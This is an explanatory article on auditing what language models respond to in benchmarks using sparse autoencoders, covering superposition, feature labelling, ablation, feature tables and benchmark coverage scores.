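# Auditing what language models respond to in benchmarks with sparse features

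## Benchmarks, activations and sparse features

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. People mostly compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking the answers. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) represents a benchmark as a triple of inputs, reference answers and a scoring function. For a set of maths word problems, the inputs are the problems, the reference answers are the correct numbers, and the scoring function might give one point for a match and zero otherwise. The model's score is the average number of points per problem.

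Readers usually take that average as a measure of a capability, something the model can also do on new items of the same kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark captures the capability it claims to measure. An average can mislead regardless of how the model got its answers. Bohacek and colleagues cite an earlier breakdown of MATH, a set of competition problems, in which the overall score was 54% but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%.

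Splitting by topic doesn't explain how a model reached a right answer, though. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 multiple-choice physics questions right. One works through the physics, while the other mostly picks the longest option, because whoever wrote the test tended to word the correct option more carefully and at greater length. Option length is then a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the test set without requiring the ability the test should measure. If the options were all the same length, the second model's score would fall towards chance, while the first model's would barely change.

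A model could also reach 80 by recalling questions it saw in training. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files, as well as blog posts and worked solutions that repeat its problems; fine-tuning sets include questions in the benchmark's style; and some developers deliberately add test items to raise a score. Paraphrases and translations also count, so a search for exact matches will miss some contamination. Contamination doesn't guarantee recall, since a model may have seen a sum in training and still calculate the answer.

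A model can solve some benchmark items, guess others from cues and recite memorised answers to the rest, and its answers don't show which it did. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) similarly argues that a single score combines generalisation with a separate capacity for passing exams. To distinguish these, researchers can alter the test items or use specialised tools to examine what happens inside the model while it works on them.

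### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, i.e. a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with $h^{(\ell)}$ for a token's vector as it enters layer $\ell$, and leaving out normalisation steps:

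$$h^{(\ell+1/2)} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell+1/2)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell+1/2)})$$

(The attention term also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the notation omits.) The residual stream is this running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. Qwen3-8B, one of the open models that *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) analysed, has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 200-token exam question produces 7,200 residual-stream activations, or about 29 million numbers.

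### Superposition

Reading activations one neuron at a time works badly. A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's internal vector, usually one in the middle of an MLP. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If this neuron fires on a test item, the firing alone doesn't reveal which of the four was present.

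The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction (a particular mix of neurons) instead of its own neuron. A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so any more must overlap with others, and reading one picks up some interference from those it overlaps with. Superposition is still worthwhile because most properties are absent from most text, so few interfere at once.

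*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, small enough to work by hand, in which two properties share a single number. The first property adds 1 when present, and the second subtracts 1. A positive total is read as the first property and a negative total as the second. This reading fails only when both are present, because the total is then zero, the same as when neither is. If each property appears independently with probability $p$, both are present with probability $p^2$, and the reader recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each property's variance, which is about 99% when $p$ is 1%. A purely linear reader, which can only rescale and shift the number, never recovers more than 50% however rare the properties are, so this example requires some nonlinearity, though a very simple one is enough. A linear reader can also succeed in a wide enough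 layer, but to recover every combination of properties it needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as the square of the number of properties present at once. For some nonlinear methods, the number of dimensions grows only roughly in proportion to the number of properties present.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that two properties stored at right angles will both show up in both neurons if their directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which superposition was impossible and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy example of four mutually exclusive properties and a neuron that can only be on or off. The prediction loss is lower when the neuron covers two properties (about 0.7) than when it marks only one (about 0.8). Whatever the cause, polysemanticity makes neurons poorly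 suited to describing test items in a benchmark audit.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature. It has a direction, which stays fixed after training, and an activation value, which varies from token to token and is usually zero. The dictionary is the full set of features that one SAE has learned for one layer of one model. (Some papers say "latent" or "concept" for feature.)

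The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and supplies the nonlinearity. The directions $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

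$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the feature values and so pushes most of them to zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without a sparsity term, the SAE could reconstruct its input without disentangling anything. Increasing the constant $\lambda$ makes fewer features fire but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

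A top-k SAE enforces sparsity without a penalty by keeping the $k$ largest feature values for each token and setting the rest to zero. The Qwen Team's SAEs for Qwen3-8B are top-k SAEs with roughly 64,000 features per layer and $k$ set to 50 or 100, so fewer than one in 600 features is active on any token.

An invented example in two dimensions shows what the sparsity rule does. Suppose the dictionary has three directions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the activation is $(1.2,1.6)$. The first two features rebuild it exactly at values 1.2 and 1.6, and the third rebuilds it alone at 2.0, since $2.0 \times (0.6,0.8) = (1.2,1.6)$. Both reconstructions have zero loss, but the L1 penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the pair and $2.0\lambda$ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Under a top-k rule with $k=1$, only the third feature can rebuild the activation exactly.

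The encoder has to make that choice in one pass. It can't just measure how far the activation lies along each direction, because the results, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, are all positive, and a decoder that used all three would return $(2.4,3.2)$, twice the original activation. But the encoder's weights can differ from the decoder's directions. For example, weights of $(1,-0.75)$ for the first feature give 1 on the activation $(1,0)$ and 0 on $(1.2,1.6)$.

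The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of active features. With only the third feature active at value $a$, the loss is $(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 0.2$, that gives 1.9 instead of 2.0. This shrinkage is one reason researchers moved to top-k and to JumpReLU, which zeroes every value below a learned threshold.

Suppose that, in the example, $(1,0)$ stands for "chemistry", $(0,1)$ for "asks for a percentage", and $(0.6,0.8)$ for "percentage problem in chemistry". The sparse solution then leaves the chemistry feature at zero on a chemistry question. Shi and colleagues call this absorption, where a specific feature takes over from a general one in some contexts. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so we can't tell from reconstruction which one matches the model's own computation.

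A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder form as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's features describe a state.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Larger dictionaries followed in 2024, with 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were live. Researchers chose these dictionary sizes, so they are not counts of the concepts in the model.

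### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a direction and an index number but no name. A label is a short description of a feature, usually written by another language model because people can't label millions of features by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of mostly web text through the model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired and how strongly, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe the common pattern. The text sample can miss rare features. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of those in a layer never fired on the sample.

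A feature's label depends on the excerpts used to write it. Labels based on the excerpts where the feature fires most strongly are short and specific, but they fail on excerpts where it fires more weakly. Sampling excerpts from the whole range of strengths gives labels that cover more cases but are sometimes too broad to be informative.

Paulo and colleagues score a label as a classifier, by testing whether someone who knew only the label could tell where the feature fires. In detection, a second language model sees the label and an excerpt and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are right. In simulation, the older method, the model predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Scoring 100,000 features with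 Llama 70B would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. On 81 labels that people also rated, the two cheaper methods tracked the human ratings about as well as simulation or better, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

All three scores concern the text on which a feature fires, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though no simple description fits the inputs that trigger it. For such features, Shu and colleagues describe an alternative method that compares the feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary and lists the words the feature makes more likely. A high score on web text also does not guarantee that the label fits exam questions.

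### Ablation and steering

Features also give researchers something to change. Ablation removes a feature's contribution during a run:

$$h' = h - z_i(h)\, d_i$$

The model then carries on from $h'$, and the researcher compares its output with the output of the normal run. Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of a direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens what the direction represents and a negative one weakens it, so ablation is equivalent to steering with $\alpha = -z_i(h)$. The Qwen Team used steering on a model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked the features active on the faulty response, found a Chinese-language feature near the top, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English.

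Ablation depends on the dictionary as well as on the model. In the two-dimensional example, removing the single feature $(0.6,0.8)$ from the activation leaves $(0,0)$. If the SAE had used the pair instead, removing $(1,0)$ from the same activation would leave $(0,1.6)$.

The formula also subtracts from the original activation $h$, not the reconstruction $\hat h$, because the SAE's copy is never perfect and the leftover $h - \hat h$ can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues report that, in a 70-million-parameter model, removing the leftovers from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Feeding the model $\hat h$ minus one feature would therefore test the removal of both the feature and the leftover at once.

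Steering with SAEs has a mixed record as a way to control a model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports better results than earlier work, but still slightly worse than prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for such methods. This gap matters less in an audit, where the purpose of intervening on a feature is to find out whether it affects the answer.

### Representing, attending and using

Researchers sometimes describe a list of active features as "what the model is attending to" in a test item. Here, "attending to" means that the activation contains something that fits the feature's label. Attention weights are a different quantity. For each token, each unit of the attention mechanism (a head) computes a set of weights that sum to one and determine how much it takes from each position in the text so far. A large weight from the answer position to option C shows where information came from, but not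 whether the head picked up the option's content, its length or its place in the list. Features at the answer position might distinguish these if their labels are accurate, but they don't show which token the information came from.

A model can also represent a property without using it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on raw activations to predict a label such as "option C is the longest". Shi and colleagues point out that probes can read many properties of the input even from randomly initialised networks, so a probe can succeed on a property that the model doesn't use. An active SAE feature may likewise play no part in the model's answer. If a "longest option" feature fired on most of the questions that the second physics model got right, this would show that the model represents option length. Testing whether it picks answers by length would require ablating the feature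 and rescoring the model on the test.

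## Turning a test set into a table of features

A feature table records how strongly each feature fired on each test item. An auditor needs this record to find out whether a model has a "longest option" feature and which questions it fires on. The table has one row per item and one column per feature, with a single number in each cell, plus a column for the item's score. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, has 1,319 test items, so with a dictionary of 64,000 features the table has about 84 million cells, most of them zero.

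To build the table, the auditor fixes the prompt format, runs the items through a model, encodes the activations with an SAE, reduces each feature's values across an item's tokens to a single value, and stores the results beside the item's score. These steps aren't difficult, but several choices in them affect which features look important.

### Fixing the prompt and running the items

The prompt format covers everything the model receives besides the question: a system prompt, worked examples, the markers between the user's turn and the model's, and an instruction such as "answer with one letter". Features fire on this text too, and even a short addition can change what a model does. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 2,000 coding problems to Gemini 2.5 Flash, once without a system prompt and once with the line "You are being evaluated".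 The share of responses in which a judge model found structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher with the added line.

It is therefore natural to extract features from prompts in the exact format of the scored run. If the features come from bare questions and the scores from a chat-formatted run with five worked examples, the table pairs features from one condition with scores from another. Bare questions make more sense when the table only describes a test set, for example to compare it with another one, because they keep out features of the chat format and worked examples.

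Bohacek and colleagues estimate that recording features adds roughly one matrix multiplication at a single layer, a small fraction of the computation needed to run the model.

Tokens with extremely large activations are better left out of the table. In many models, the first token's activation is far larger than the rest in almost any text. The Qwen Team removed extremely large activations before training the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope*, and in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B most of these came from the first token. Those SAEs never learned to encode such activations, so the features that fire on them probably mean little. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that dropping the first token removed most of the distortion in Llama-3.1-8B but almost none in Qwen-2.5-7B, so filtering by activation size is safer. In the Qwen-Scope layers they checked, cutoffs of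 5, 10 and 20 times the median size each removed about 0.8% of activations.

### The tested model's dictionary or a reader's

The most direct option is an SAE trained on the model under test. Bohacek and colleagues prefer it to a general-purpose text embedding (a dense vector that summarises a text's meaning) because the embedding would not show what the tested model represents. An SAE also lets the auditor ablate a suspicious feature and rescore the model.

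The alternative is to use a reader model, a separate model with its own SAE that only processes the text. The resulting table has the same shape, but its columns describe how the reader encodes the items. One reader can be used for any number of tested models, including closed ones.

Jiang and colleagues built a data-analysis toolkit on this idea. They ran text through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 50 using a million chat conversations. The SAE has 65,536 features, 61,521 of which had labels. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which would matter to anyone auditing a safety benchmark. They tried the toolkit on four tasks.

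To compare datasets, they calculated the share of texts in each dataset on which each feature fired, then subtracted one share from the other. They tested this on film descriptions of different genres and on answers in different tones, where the differences were known. GPT-5 graded the top five features against the true difference, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for something related. The averages were 0.75 and 0.8. They then compared Grok-4's responses to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other models, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. It cost two to eight times as much to have a language model look for such differences directly.

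Researchers looked for correlations by searching for pairs of features that often fired on the same texts although their labels had little in common. To test this method, they hid ten odd texts, some of them in Croatian and full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the odd pairings. A language model that read the same texts found the pairings only in some orderings of the texts.

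For the clustering task, Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 solutions from the GSM8K benchmark and kept only the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". Clustering on these features grouped the solutions by how they were written, such as with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since", while ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. The style groups were less distinct than most of the subject groups. Given only the group descriptions, a language model assigned between 55% and 75% of solutions to the correct style group, compared with 42% to 98% for the embedding groups.

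In retrieval, where the task was to find texts with a given property, features generally matched or beat embeddings across six collections, but results varied a lot by property. On reasoning traces, using features instead of embeddings raised average precision (1 is a perfect ranking) from 0.48 to 0.76 for "considers an edge case" but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.80 for traces that weigh the options of a multiple-choice question.

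One of Jiang and colleagues' case studies shows what a reader can and can't establish in an audit. In 10,000 training examples for the model Tulu-3, features for maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompts occurred together with "hope" features in the responses, because maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The reader's features described the training data but couldn't show whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, so the researchers wrote new prompts and ran Tulu-3 on them. It produced the phrase, even on some coding questions, when the prompt had several parts and a named character.

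Bohacek and colleagues tested the use of another model's SAE more directly by analysing Llama 3.1 8B's scores twice, once with its own SAE and once with the activations and SAE of Gemma 2 2B. The two analyses agreed on themes but not on individual features. For example, a Llama feature for "Explaining time requirements and duration" corresponded only to a broader Gemma feature for "Dates and numeric sequences". Another model's activations and SAE therefore seem good enough for describing test items and suggesting what to investigate, but a claim about what the tested model represents needs that model's own SAE.

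### Dictionaries available in 2026

Whether a dictionary exists for the tested model depends mostly on who made the model. Qwen-Scope contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Each group has a separate SAE for every layer. The five dense models each have two groups, whose SAEs have 32,000 to 80,000 features and keep 50 or 100 of them per token. The two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token, each have one group of SAEs with 32,000 features and one with 128,000.

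In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained dictionaries that span several layers.

Developers usually report benchmark scores for chat-tuned models, but six of the seven models in the Qwen release, all except Qwen3.5-27B, are base models without that tuning. An auditor of another Qwen chat model would have to use an SAE trained on its base version. That SAE may lack features that only appeared with tuning. By contrast, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that every SAE for a pretrained model in that release has a counterpart adapted to the chat model.

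Closed frontier models have no comparable public dictionaries. Their developers can train SAEs internally, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Sonnet, but customers normally receive text and not activations. Outsiders therefore couldn't apply a dictionary even if the developer published one, and have to use the reader approach instead.

### Choosing layer, width and sparsity

For Qwen3-8B alone, Qwen-Scope offers 72 dictionaries (36 layers at two sparsity levels). Choosing among them by reconstruction is risky. Delisle and Tan show that the usual measure, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces, can be badly misleading. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, extreme activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE that reproduces this direction well scores well even if it reproduces the rest poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B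 explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

They also checked public dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically about 2.1 times the overall figure. In Qwen-Scope it was about 99 times the overall figure, but this fell to 1.03 times when they filtered out extreme activations, roughly as the Qwen Team did in training. Reconstruction scores for Qwen-Scope are therefore informative if the auditor also drops the tokens with extreme activations.

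Even an honest reconstruction score doesn't show that the features are useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built SAEBench to test dictionaries on tasks such as detecting concepts, and found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably improve the results. SAEBench became the standard suite. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its metrics, including these three:

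- Sparse probing picks a few features and trains a classifier on them to detect a property, such as a text's language. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased classifier, trained for example on data in which all doctors are male. It measures how much of the bias disappears after ablation of the features most associated with gender.
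- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the features that matter most to one classifier, such as a detector for one profession, and checks that classifiers for other professions suffer less.

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for sae-probes, 4.4% for SCR with ten ablated features, and 23% for TPP with 50 ablated features. A single TPP run therefore gives little information about an SAE.

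He then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. A sensible metric should rise as training proceeds, but both SCR and TPP fell when 500 features were ablated. He also compared four very similar SAE designs, each trained from three seeds. He could tell the designs apart with any confidence on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven were plain reconstruction measures.

Finally, Chanin used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, so that he could measure how well each of 35 trained SAEs had recovered the true ones. On tasks that the SAEs should have handled, sparse probing with 16 features had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 with true quality. TPP at its usual setting of ten features had a correlation of −0.03. SCR's correlation was 0.65 at ten features but −0.64 at 500, and even at ten its score for a perfect dictionary was lower than for 11 of the 35 trained ones.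 Chanin recommends dropping both TPP and SCR. This is a particular problem for benchmark audits, since SCR is the metric that most resembles removing a shortcut.

The audit's training runs all used Gemma 2 2B, and its synthetic test couldn't cover metrics that need real text. Despite these limits, it leaves an auditor with fairly little basis for choosing a dictionary. They can use sae-probes to rule out poor dictionaries, but probably not to choose between two decent ones.

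A small trial on the auditor's own question may be more useful. The Qwen Team ran a similar trial on toxic text. For each language, they took 4,000 labelled examples, looked for features that fired more often on the toxic ones, and tested those features on 1,000 other examples, layer by layer. In English, the best layers were in a narrow band in the middle-to-late part of the model and reached an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines the share of toxic texts that are flagged with the share of flagged texts that are toxic). An auditor interested in option length could label a few hundred questions by whether the longest option is correct and run the same comparison. The examples used to pick the layer should be separate from those used to report how well it works, or the reported score will be too high.

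Dictionary width matters when the property is specific. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their hidden-text test with a 16,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, it recovered none of the pairings, and none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". A 65,000-feature dictionary recovered some. But a wide dictionary can split one property over several columns, each active on too few items to analyse. There is even less evidence to guide the choice of sparsity, so a practical approach is to build the table at both available settings and check whether the finding holds.

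### From many tokens to one value

The SAE produces a value for each feature on each token, and the table has room for one per item. With $z_t$ for a feature's value on token $t$ of an item with $T$ tokens, the three common reductions are:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_t z_t, \qquad \text{last token} = z_T$$

Bohacek and colleagues average each feature's activation over the tokens, while Jiang and colleagues take the maximum. The Qwen Team use the activation at the last token when they compare benchmarks. In their toxicity classifier, they take the maximum and record only whether it is above zero.

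The method used to combine a feature's activations across tokens can change which feature ranks higher. In a hypothetical ten-token item, feature A fires at 5.0 on only one token, in the middle, while feature B fires at 0.6 on all ten. A ranks higher by maximum activation (5.0 versus 0.6), but B ranks higher by mean activation (0.6 versus 0.5) and by activation on the last token (0.6 versus 0).

| Reduction | Feature A | Feature B | Ranked first |
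|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Last token | 0 | 0.6 | B |

If A stands for "the word *not* reverses the question" and B for "exam-style English", the mean ranks B higher, even though it is the less interesting feature. Recording only whether a feature fired anywhere would give both the same score.

Bohacek and colleagues chose the mean so that long items wouldn't dominate the totals. The mean suits properties of a whole text, such as its language or subject, but it dilutes anything brief. If the item grew to twenty tokens and A still fired once, A's mean would halve to 0.25 even though the item still contained the decisive word.

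The maximum keeps brief events, but it tends to rise with item length. Suppose a feature fires by accident on one token in a thousand. It will fire at least once in about 2% of 20-token items and 18% of 200-token items. If long questions are also harder, the feature will correlate with low scores only because of length. The table should therefore include each item's token count, so that the auditor can compare items of similar length.

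The model is about to name an option at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt, and attention may already have gathered much of the information the answer depends on there. This token is also often the same piece of template in every item, which makes rows easy to compare. Using it alone limits the number of active features in each row. With a top-k SAE and $k = 50$, the last token yields at most 50 active features, while the maximum over 200 tokens can yield up to 10,000. But some information may reach the last token only after the layer the SAE covers, and the row then omits it.

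The maximum seems the best starting point for finding shortcuts, because the cue is often a short stretch of text. The last token can then serve as a check on which features are active when the model is about to answer. Keeping the token-level values takes little storage and lets the auditor compute all three versions. For GSM8K, at 200 tokens per item and $k = 50$, there are about 13 million non-zero values.

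### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

All three reductions also depend on which tokens they include. Bohacek and colleagues average over the tokens of the item's input, and the Qwen Team's benchmark analysis uses the last token of the test item. Both use only tokens that come before the model's answer, so a link between a feature and the score can't be a by-product of the answer.

A feature column computed from generated tokens can record the failure it is meant to explain. Jiang and colleagues found a feature labelled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop". On a maths test, it would fire on responses that never reach an answer and therefore score zero. The column would predict failure very well but would not show which questions cause it.

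A table that leaves out the response may also miss properties that appear only there, such as checking an edge case, because many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The solution is to keep separate columns for the prompt and the response, much as Jiang and colleagues encoded the two separately in the Tulu-3 study. Pooling them would make any mean reflect mostly the response, since 3,000 tokens of reasoning after a 100-token question are 97% of the tokens.

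For an open model, the auditor can add the response columns later. An activation depends only on the text up to its token, so running the saved prompt and response through the model in one pass reproduces the activations from generation, apart from small rounding differences. If the model answered each question several times, each response needs its own row and score. The prompt columns are identical across the rows for the same question, so only the response columns can help explain why the model got it right once and wrong the next time.

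## Measuring what a benchmark covers and repeats

Before looking at the score column, an auditor can add up a feature's column in the feature table to see how much of that feature the benchmark contains, and compare rows to see how often items repeat each other. Researchers have used sums like these to suggest questions to add to a benchmark and, in one case, a whole benchmark that evaluators could drop.

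### A coverage score

Coverage is how strongly or how often a benchmark activates a given feature. Bohacek and colleagues measure it as part of a method they call Competency Gaps. They start from $\tilde s_{c,i}$, feature $c$'s mean activation over the tokens of item $i$, and add it up over all the items in benchmark $b$. The raw total is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of items, and because activations are larger in some models and layers than in others. Dividing it by the average total across all $K$ features in the dictionary removes both problems:

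$$\chi^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i} \tilde s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i} \tilde s_{c',i}}$$

A feature scores 1 if it activates as much as the benchmark's average feature, and 0 if it never fires.

If a dictionary had four features with totals of 6, 1, 1 and 0 on a benchmark, the average total would be 2. Dividing each total by that average would give coverage scores of 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Coverage scores average 1 on any benchmark, so each one measures a feature's total relative to the totals of the other features. If the first total rose to 14, the average would rise to 4 and the two middle scores would fall to 0.25, even though the benchmark would contain as much of those two features as before.

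A few features that fire strongly on every item can therefore lower the scores of all the others. When Bohacek and colleagues analysed Llama 3.1 8B, one of the ten best-covered features was labelled "New conversation or topic segment boundary marker". With Gemma 2 2B's SAE, "The start of a document" ranked near the top. Both labels seem to describe the opening tokens, where activations can be extremely large, so leaving those tokens out would probably raise the coverage of the other features. The score also compares features by their raw values, which are larger for some features than for others wherever they fire. An auditor could correct for this by dividing each feature's total by its usual level on ordinary text.

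For a suite of benchmarks, Bohacek and colleagues average a feature's scores, counting 0 for any benchmark in which it never fires. Each benchmark has the same weight, however many items it has. They call a feature missing if the suite average is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, so a missing feature may still fire in some benchmarks. In a suite of ten, for example, a feature that fires in only one benchmark counts as missing if its score there is below about 0.067. They use "benchmark gap" for concepts that a benchmark represents inadequately, and the gaps worth fixing are those within its intended scope.

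### What ten benchmarks left out

The main analysis of Llama 3.1 8B used ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, maths, reasoning and social bias. Most features had low coverage scores, and a few had very high ones. Besides the boundary marker, the top ten included a feature for English Premier League football, "especially about Manchester teams". Together, the benchmarks missed 314 features, or about 1%. Each benchmark alone missed at least 30% of features, except Vectara, which tests whether models can summarise documents without inventing facts.

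Vectara is probably a major reason the suite's total is as low as 314. In a separate comparison, Bohacek and colleagues had a language model match Llama features to seven broad qualities of a prompt, such as domain knowledge and complexity. For each quality, the matched features' average coverage was between 0.38 and 0.98 in Vectara, but at most 0.22 in each of the ten other benchmarks compared. The football feature counts as covered if it fires on a match report that the model has to summarise, even though the item tests summarising and not knowledge of football.

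Many of the missing or least-covered features concern the assistant itself, such as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Others concern law, such as "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Bohacek and colleagues infer that the benchmarks stress instruction-following and neglect polite refusals and discussion of the AI itself. But they computed coverage from the questions alone, and a feature for an assistant explaining itself may fire mainly on replies. Their analysis of LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt, partly addresses this problem because it included the replies. The feature "The assistant should reject inappropriate or NSFW requests" still had some of the lowest coverage there. Settling the question would require recomputing coverage for the original ten benchmarks with replies included.

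A feature can also be missing even when the benchmarks cover its topic. When the researchers used an SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, one of the features missing from the whole suite had the label "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry". Yet the suite includes MATH, which has trigonometry problems. Perhaps the label is too broad, or more specific features fire instead on those problems, or the feature fires only when the model writes out a solution. Someone who relied on the label alone would add trigonometry questions that the suite doesn't need.

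### Which gaps matter

A maths test doesn't need to cover football, so an auditor has to work out which of the missing 30% is relevant. Bohacek and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of each benchmark and the labels of the features the benchmark missed, then asked which were "absolutely critical" for the evaluation. For Social IQA, a test of social common sense, the selected features included "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody". For AGI Eval, a set of questions from human exams, they included "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". The researchers explored these cases in a web tool but report only examples, not a total, so it's unclear how large the relevant gaps are.

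Gemini also judged every labelled feature, whether or not it was missing from a benchmark. It read the labels in groups of 20 and decided, for each benchmark, whether activating the feature would plausibly help or hurt accuracy. Of Llama's 45,199 labelled features, it marked 4.9% as relevant to WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to), 9.8% to GSM8K, 11.2% to MATH and 34.5% to Vectara. The raw number of missing features therefore means little, since GSM8K could miss 90% of these features and still include every one that Gemini considered relevant.

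Gemini's judgement takes the benchmark's purpose into account, which activations alone can't do, but it depends on the feature labels. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share judged relevant was 30.7% with Llama's dictionary and 53.1% with Gemma's. The benchmarks ranked similarly with both dictionaries, which Bohacek and colleagues take as a sign that the judgements reflect the benchmarks more than the SAEs. But Gemini read both sets of labels, so its assumptions about each benchmark could also explain the agreement. As a check, an auditor could mix well-covered features into the list of missing ones without telling Gemini. If Gemini judged both kinds relevant equally often, its judgements would be weak evidence of a gap.

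The most convincing gaps are those the researchers could confirm without the feature table. They analysed SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks from twelve Python projects, with Qwen3-4B and its transcoders. "Compilation" and "computer security" were among the least-covered features, and none of the twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. "Web development code" and "Data plots and analysis" were among the best covered, and the projects include the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. This match suggests that the scores reflect what the benchmark contains, although the list of projects alone would have shown the same pattern.

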